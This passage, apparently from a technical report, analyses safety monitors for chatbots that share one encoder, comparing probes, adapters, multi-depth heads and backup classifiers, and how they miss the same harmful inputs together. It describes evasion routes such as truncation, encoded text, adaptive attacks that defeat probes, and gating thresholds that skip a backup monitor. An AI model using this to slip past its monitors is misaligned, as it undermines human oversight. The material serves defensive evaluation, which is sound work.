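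In some documented cases, a commercial service's scores have moved together. Google's Perspective API rates comments for toxicity and several other attributes, and the scores for all of them changed over time, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Toxicity scores were among the three that changed least, but they generally fell, so anyone who compared a new language model's scores with old published ones could have wrongly concluded that the new model was less toxic. The summary does not link the changes to a shared encoder, and retraining several separate models at once could produce the same pattern.

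OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a similar change in 2024. One new model, built on GPT-4o, took over hate, violence, self-harm and the other categories, with newly calibrated scores. Customers would have had to recheck every category threshold they had chosen on the old model. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide recommends using the category scores for routing, audit trails and human-review queues, so a shift in scores can also change human reviewers' workload.

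Even an update with a narrow purpose can change a model's scores. In *Updated attack score model* (2025), Cloudflare told customers to expect some changes in scores after an update meant to reduce false alarms. That model detects attacks on websites and is not a safety classifier for chatbots, but its customers also set thresholds on its scores.

Uber's system avoids much of this by changing instructions instead of weights. Each agent has its own written lists of allowed and forbidden requests, and one model applies them all, to both prompts and replies. Pal and colleagues test each new list on three sets of examples, run it on live traffic without acting on the verdicts, and then enforce it for a limited share of users. If something goes wrong, they restore the previous list. Changing one agent's lists doesn't affect the other agents, though replacing the model would still affect them all.

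### Faults that reach every judgment

Some faults occur before any head runs, and the simplest is truncation. Minko and colleagues set a maximum length of 384 tokens for GLiNER Guard, which makes six kinds of judgment, including safety, attacks and personal data. If the software cuts a longer text at that point, a harmful request in the discarded part will get past all six. In models that also put the list of labels into the input, a longer list leaves less room for the text.

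Uber's guard rejects prompts above its length limit, which make up 2.1% of its traffic, instead of truncating them. Some of those prompts are presumably harmless, so Uber accepts false alarms to avoid having all the heads miss the same harmful prompt.

Text preparation can fail in the same way. Reflex-Guard decodes disguised text before the encoder reads it. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it caught all 100 harmful prompts in one encoded format with this step, and 7% without it. Any other heads on that encoder would have received the same unreadable input, but one repair would fix the problem for all of them. Separate monitors would be just as exposed if they all received their text from the same preparation step.

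Compressing or converting the encoder to make it run faster also affects everything that depends on it. SecuPi's version of GLiGuard stores the encoder in one file and the scoring network in another, so an error in converting the encoder would affect every label. No public report appears to describe a compression fault that disabled several safety judgments at once, but developers could easily miss a small loss of accuracy if they tested only one judgment afterward.

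Finally, the software that serves the model can fail to return any answer. Minko and colleagues found that, under heavy load, 12.95% of requests to GLiNER2 failed with one software setup and none failed with two others. When a request to a bundled model fails, the operator gets no verdicts and must either block the text or let it through unchecked. If four separate monitors each failed independently on 12.95% of requests, all four would fail on only 0.03% of requests, but at least one would fail on 43%. Separate monitors would therefore nearly always provide some verdict, but an operator who required all four verdicts would have to block or retry far more often.

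## Arrangements between one bundled model and fully separate ones

Developers can share most of the computation between judgments and still keep some parts separate. They can freeze the encoder, give each judgment an adapter, attach heads at different depths, train heads to differ, or add one separate monitor alongside a bundled model. No published study appears to have compared how often several judgments miss on the same input across these designs. Most tests on safety classifiers measure the accuracy of one judgment, and most of the evidence about training heads to differ comes from image models.

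### Heads on a frozen encoder

Heads on a frozen encoder cannot interfere with one another, but they still share its faults. A chatbot can serve as the frozen encoder for the small heads that monitor it. These heads, called probes, add almost no computation.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested such monitors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Some were probes, and others were retrained copies of the model's last layers that took their input from the frozen layers below. The table compares them with standalone classifiers built from smaller models. It gives the computation each one uses as a percentage of the watched model's. Percentages with an asterisk are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture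 confidential.

| Monitor | Added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1%* | Below a standalone classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25%* | Slightly above a standalone classifier costing about 25% |

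The first probe does badly on long prompts because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. The second scores each token, keeps a running average that gives the newest score half the weight, and outputs that average's highest value.

Retraining 2 to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. A developer might therefore give each judgment its own final layer. By the illustrative figures, four such layers would need 17% as much compute as four standalone classifiers of similar accuracy. But the study covered only one judgment, and others might need more layers.

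Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that they did not test the monitors against people trying to defeat them, and say such adaptive testing is necessary before deployment. The human-written attacks in their test set targeted Claude 3.5 models, while the monitors ran on Claude 3 Sonnet models.

Freezing the encoder does not necessarily lower accuracy. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a small network to the last layer of Gemma 2 9B and trained it on WildGuard's data. Its F1 averaged 79.3 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on two sets of replies, while a version of WildGuard built on the same base model averaged 77.1 and 82.9. ShieldHead also learned to score individual tokens, which may explain its lead. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the head took 0.4 ms per token and the chatbot itself took 48 ms.

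The choice of encoder could matter more than whether it is frozen. ShieldHead's F1 on one set of replies fell from 88.5 to 76.7 when Xuan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B. The head's design matters too, since a five-layer head scored about 5 points higher than a one-layer head.

### When a monitor reads the model it watches

A probe on a chatbot depends on the chatbot as well as on the other probes. A jailbreak changes the chatbot's internal state so that the chatbot answers a request it would normally refuse. If the same change lowers the probe's score, the chatbot's refusal and the monitor fail together. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues mention this integration with the chatbot as one reason probes might do worse than standalone classifiers under direct attack.

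There is also a reason to expect probes to do better. To answer a disguised request usefully, a chatbot must work out what the user wants, so its representation should contain that information. A small separate monitor might not understand the disguise. Heavy disguises also make the chatbot less useful to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% for one attack and 49% for the other.

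However, a probe may miss information that the representation contains. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a probe on a chatbot's middle layers blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts that an adaptive attack had altered. Even the highest-scoring altered prompt was well below the threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped.

This dependence also makes maintenance harder. A new version of the chatbot produces different representations, so the developer has to retest every probe and probably retrain it. A standalone monitor keeps working, although the new chatbot may write kinds of replies that were not in the monitor's training data.

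### A separate adapter for each judgment

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) presents an early guard of this type, designed for phones and other devices with little memory. The chatbot's weights stay frozen. The system switches on a LoRA adapter and a safety head to check a text, and switching them off restores the original chatbot exactly.

LoRA-Guard added 4.2 million parameters to Llama 2 7B and reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 on ToxicChat. A fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 0.78, but that figure came from another study and probably covered prompts only, while LoRA-Guard also received the replies. LoRA-Guard sometimes transferred poorly to new data. When Elesedy and colleagues trained the Llama 3 version on a set of 1,680 prompts from OpenAI, it scored 0.39 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.90 after training on ToxicChat. In the other direction,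 the version trained on ToxicChat scored almost as well on the OpenAI prompts as the version trained on them.

LoRA-Guard used one adapter for all its categories. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that sends each request to a suitable model. The software uses a common encoder with separate adapters for jailbreaks, personal data and other judgments. Six separate 150-million-parameter models would need 900 million parameters, while the shared design needs little more than 150 million. The paper's figure of about 295,000 parameters for six adapters counts only one adapted matrix in each, but even fifty times as many would add only about 10% to the encoder's size.

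These savings are only in memory, since each LoRA adapter still needs its own full run through the encoder.

Separate adapters prevent training for one judgment from harming another, and a developer can replace one adapter without touching the rest. Each adapter also produces its own representation of the text, so a rewording that evades one may not evade the others. But they all start from the same weights, so they may still miss some of the same texts, and nobody appears to have published how often this happens.

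Using adapters instead of retraining the whole encoder probably reduces accuracy only slightly. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter encoder both ways on about 29,000 prompts, with up to 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full training scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA, the adapter method. When the researchers chose both learning rates by the same search, the two methods were equivalent within a margin they had set in advance.

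*Activated LoRA* (2025) reduces the computation by switching on the adapter only after the text it has to judge, so the adapter can reuse values the base model has already stored. For a 1,000-token text followed by 10 new tokens, the paper's rough formulas give about 10,000 operations instead of a million. However, every adapter then works from the same stored values, so the method loses some of the independence that separate adapters might provide.

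Each side network that Krishna and colleagues propose adds less than 1% to the base model's computation. The table shows AUC scores with Mistral 7B as the base model. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. The last column concerns false statements in summaries.

| Monitor | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe replies | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
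| Small separate model | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Linear head on the base model | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Side network reading every layer | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Separate model of full size | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The side network is nearly as accurate as a separate model that doubles the computation. The linear head is much worse at detecting false statements, though it reached 0.83 with Qwen2.5 7B as the base model. These tests measured accuracy, but a fault in the base model could still affect every side network attached to it.

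### Heads at different depths

A developer can attach one head to an early layer and another to a later one, hoping that an attack will change one layer's representation more than the other's. This gives limited protection because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot distinguish two texts if an early layer fails to.

A head on an early layer may also be a poor monitor. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe blocked only 21 of 100 plain harmful prompts and, like their middle-layer probe, none of the 300 altered prompts. The early probe separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts, so it was mostly detecting topics.

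The best layer to probe seems to vary between models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined probes for many kinds of harm by taking the highest score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this detected harmful prompts well at middle layers and less well near either end. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The earliest layers worked worst in new applications, but the middle layer was best in only three of six models. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes on the first, middle and last layers all did much worse on unfamiliar data, so heads at different depths could fail on the same new inputs.

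Giving one head access to many layers has worked better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more. Using more layers makes a single monitor more accurate but does not provide a second one to catch the attacks it misses.

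An image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere attached classifiers to several layers and combined their scores. It also gave the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Under a standard attack, it classified 62% of images correctly in a test with ten classes and 48% in a test with a hundred. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced these figures to 11% and 14% with perturbations of the same size.

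The original result came mostly from gradient masking, caused by the random noise and the rule for combining scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple average, altered images to fool that version, and then used those images against the original system. They also averaged the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise. Because the defence combined several ideas, these attacks do not settle how much heads at different depths can add, but the heads did not stop one small change from fooling the whole system.

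### Training heads to differ

A developer can add a training penalty that grows when heads behave alike. Most tests of this penalty used groups of separate image networks, so they show what it can do when the networks do not share an encoder.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, a method that penalises networks for agreeing on how likely each wrong answer is. Two networks that both recognise a cat might then disagree about whether "dog" or "deer" is the next most likely answer. ADP did much better than ordinary training in the original tests, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a later study with longer attacks found it less robust than first reported. ADP also cannot help heads that choose between safe and unsafe, because they have only one wrong answer.

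Training such heads so that their gradients point in different directions could work. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), networks trained this way were more accurate under every attack tested, but these were all black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the target. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also links more varied gradients to greater robustness.

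The geometry of linear heads limits what such a penalty can achieve. If two heads have equal margins, lowering their cosine from 0.8 to 0 makes an attacker move the representation only about a third farther. The penalty may also reduce accuracy, as it did in Yang and colleagues' work on apps.

Training heads on different data might make them differ without a penalty. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.25 among ten toxicity probes trained on different parts of the same dataset. If they had equal margins m, flipping all ten would take a shift of about 1.75m. The paper infers that such probes are less likely to fail together, but cosines alone are weak evidence for this. Two probes with quite different weights can still give similar scores if the weights differ mostly in directions along which real texts hardly vary.

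### A bundle backed by one separate monitor

Another option is to keep the bundle for specific judgments and add one separate model that judges only whether a text is harmful. If a fault in the bundle's encoder makes its heads miss a harmful text, the separate model may still catch it. The separate model can also back up specialised heads, whose subjects no other head in the bundle covers. The two models may still share mistakes from their training data, and the separate model adds its own false alarms.

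The best evidence comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who combined a probe on the monitored chatbot with a separate classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe had learned from the same kind of data as the classifiers, so its different encoder may explain why it added more. The paper reports only how the scores correlate and has no table of the attacks that both detectors missed.

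Anthropic's final system saves computation by running the separate classifier only on exchanges that the probe scores above a first threshold, which were about 5.5% of traffic. It then combines the two scores. In this arrangement, the classifier mostly removes false alarms. It cannot catch an attack that the probe scores below the threshold, because it never runs on that exchange. An operator who wants a backup for the bundle's misses has to run the separate classifier on everything, or at least on a random sample of what the bundle passes.

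People trying to break the final system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system, with two separate classifiers in sequence, had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the final system is more robust. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final system used about an eighth as much as the earlier one.

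Google DeepMind has tested a similar combination for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) sent prompts to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when a probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. With 8% of prompts sent on, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

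A good backup should make different mistakes from the bundle. Alderete and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with an 8-billion-parameter language model given only written instructions. The trained classifiers did better on familiar data but 8 to 23 points worse on adversarial jailbreaks. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. A general model with written instructions might therefore catch jailbreaks that trained heads miss, but the heads' false alarms would remain if the system blocks a prompt whenever any monitor flags it.

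### A comparison with invented numbers

If running an encoder takes 1 unit of computation and running a head takes 0.01, then four bundled heads use 1.04 units, four separate monitors use 4.04, and a bundle plus one general monitor uses 1.04 + 1.01 = 2.05.

Suppose also that every head and monitor misses 10% of the harmful texts it should flag. In the shared-cause model, let the shared fraction be 0.6 inside a bundle and 0.3 across models. Two overlapping heads in the bundle then both miss 0.06 + 0.04² = 6.2% of harmful texts, while two separate monitors both miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 3.5%.

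For two heads plus the general monitor, half of the bundle's shared fraction also affects the general monitor, and the other half comes from the bundle's own encoder. All three then miss 0.03 + (0.03 + 0.04²) × 0.07 = 3.2%. All the numbers in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Arrangement | Cost | Missed when one specialised head should flag | Missed when two overlapping heads should flag |
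|---|---|---|---|
| One bundle | 1.04 | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Four separate monitors | 4.04 | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Bundle plus one general monitor | 2.05 | 3.5% | 3.2% |

With these numbers, the bundle plus a general monitor misses the least and costs about half as much as four separate monitors. Its advantage is largest for specialised heads, which have no other backup.

The result depends on the general monitor detecting every kind of harm well. If it missed 20% of harmful texts instead of 10%, with the same 3% missed from shared causes, the combined miss rate for it and one specialised head would rise from 3.5% to 4.2%. If it still missed 10%, but half of each monitor's misses were shared across models, the combined rate would be 5.3%. The comparison also ignores false alarms. If each head or monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, the bundle could flag up to 4% of them, and the bundle plus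 the general monitor up to 5%.

### How to test an arrangement

To replace the invented fractions with measurements, a developer can first collect harmful texts, record which monitors should flag each one, and set every threshold on separate data. The developer then counts how often each pair of overlapping monitors misses the same texts. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmful prompts that both monitors in a pair should flag.

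| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Monitor B misses 10% of all the prompts but 40% of those that monitor A missed. If the monitors were independent, both figures would be about 10%. In the worked comparison, the second figure would be 62% for two monitors in the same bundle and 35% for two in different models.

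This second figure needs a large test set because it is based only on the texts A misses. If A misses 100 texts, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If A misses only 10 out of 100 prompts, and 4 of those are joint misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. For a system that blocks on any flag, the developer should also count the texts that every relevant monitor misses, since that number can't be calculated from the figures for pairs.

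The next step is to repeat the count on inputs that differ from the training data, such as longer texts, multi-turn conversations and other languages. The miss rates that Kramár and colleagues report for requests about cyberattacks show why this is needed.

| Harmful prompts | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long | 99% | 3% | 6% |
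| Several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |

If the test had used only short prompts, the simple probe would have looked usable, and the other two monitors would have looked as good as each other. These figures also don't determine how often two monitors miss the same input. About 9% of the stories would get past both the improved probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash if their misses were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 21%.

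The developer should then test the whole arrangement, including its combination rule, on texts deliberately altered to defeat it. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that measures of diversity usually assume ordinary inputs, which is wrong when an attacker chooses them. The developer should adapt the attacks to each arrangement's design and put equal effort into attacking each one.

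The attack itself needs testing. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained a classifier's last layer so that every image had a nearby altered version that the classifier would label differently. A sound attack should always find one, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time. An early version of their own report made the attack look too strong, because a bug allowed perturbations larger than the limit. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. A developer testing a text classifier could do the same with altered prompts, and also confirm that each one still asks for something harmful.

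After each retraining, the developer should rerun the same texts as before through every head that depends on the changed encoder, and record each head's misses and false alarms at the threshold in use. The developer should also rebuild the joint-miss table, because two heads can start missing the same texts even if their individual miss rates stay the same. These checks should cover the complete system, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can help an attacker as much as a jailbreak.
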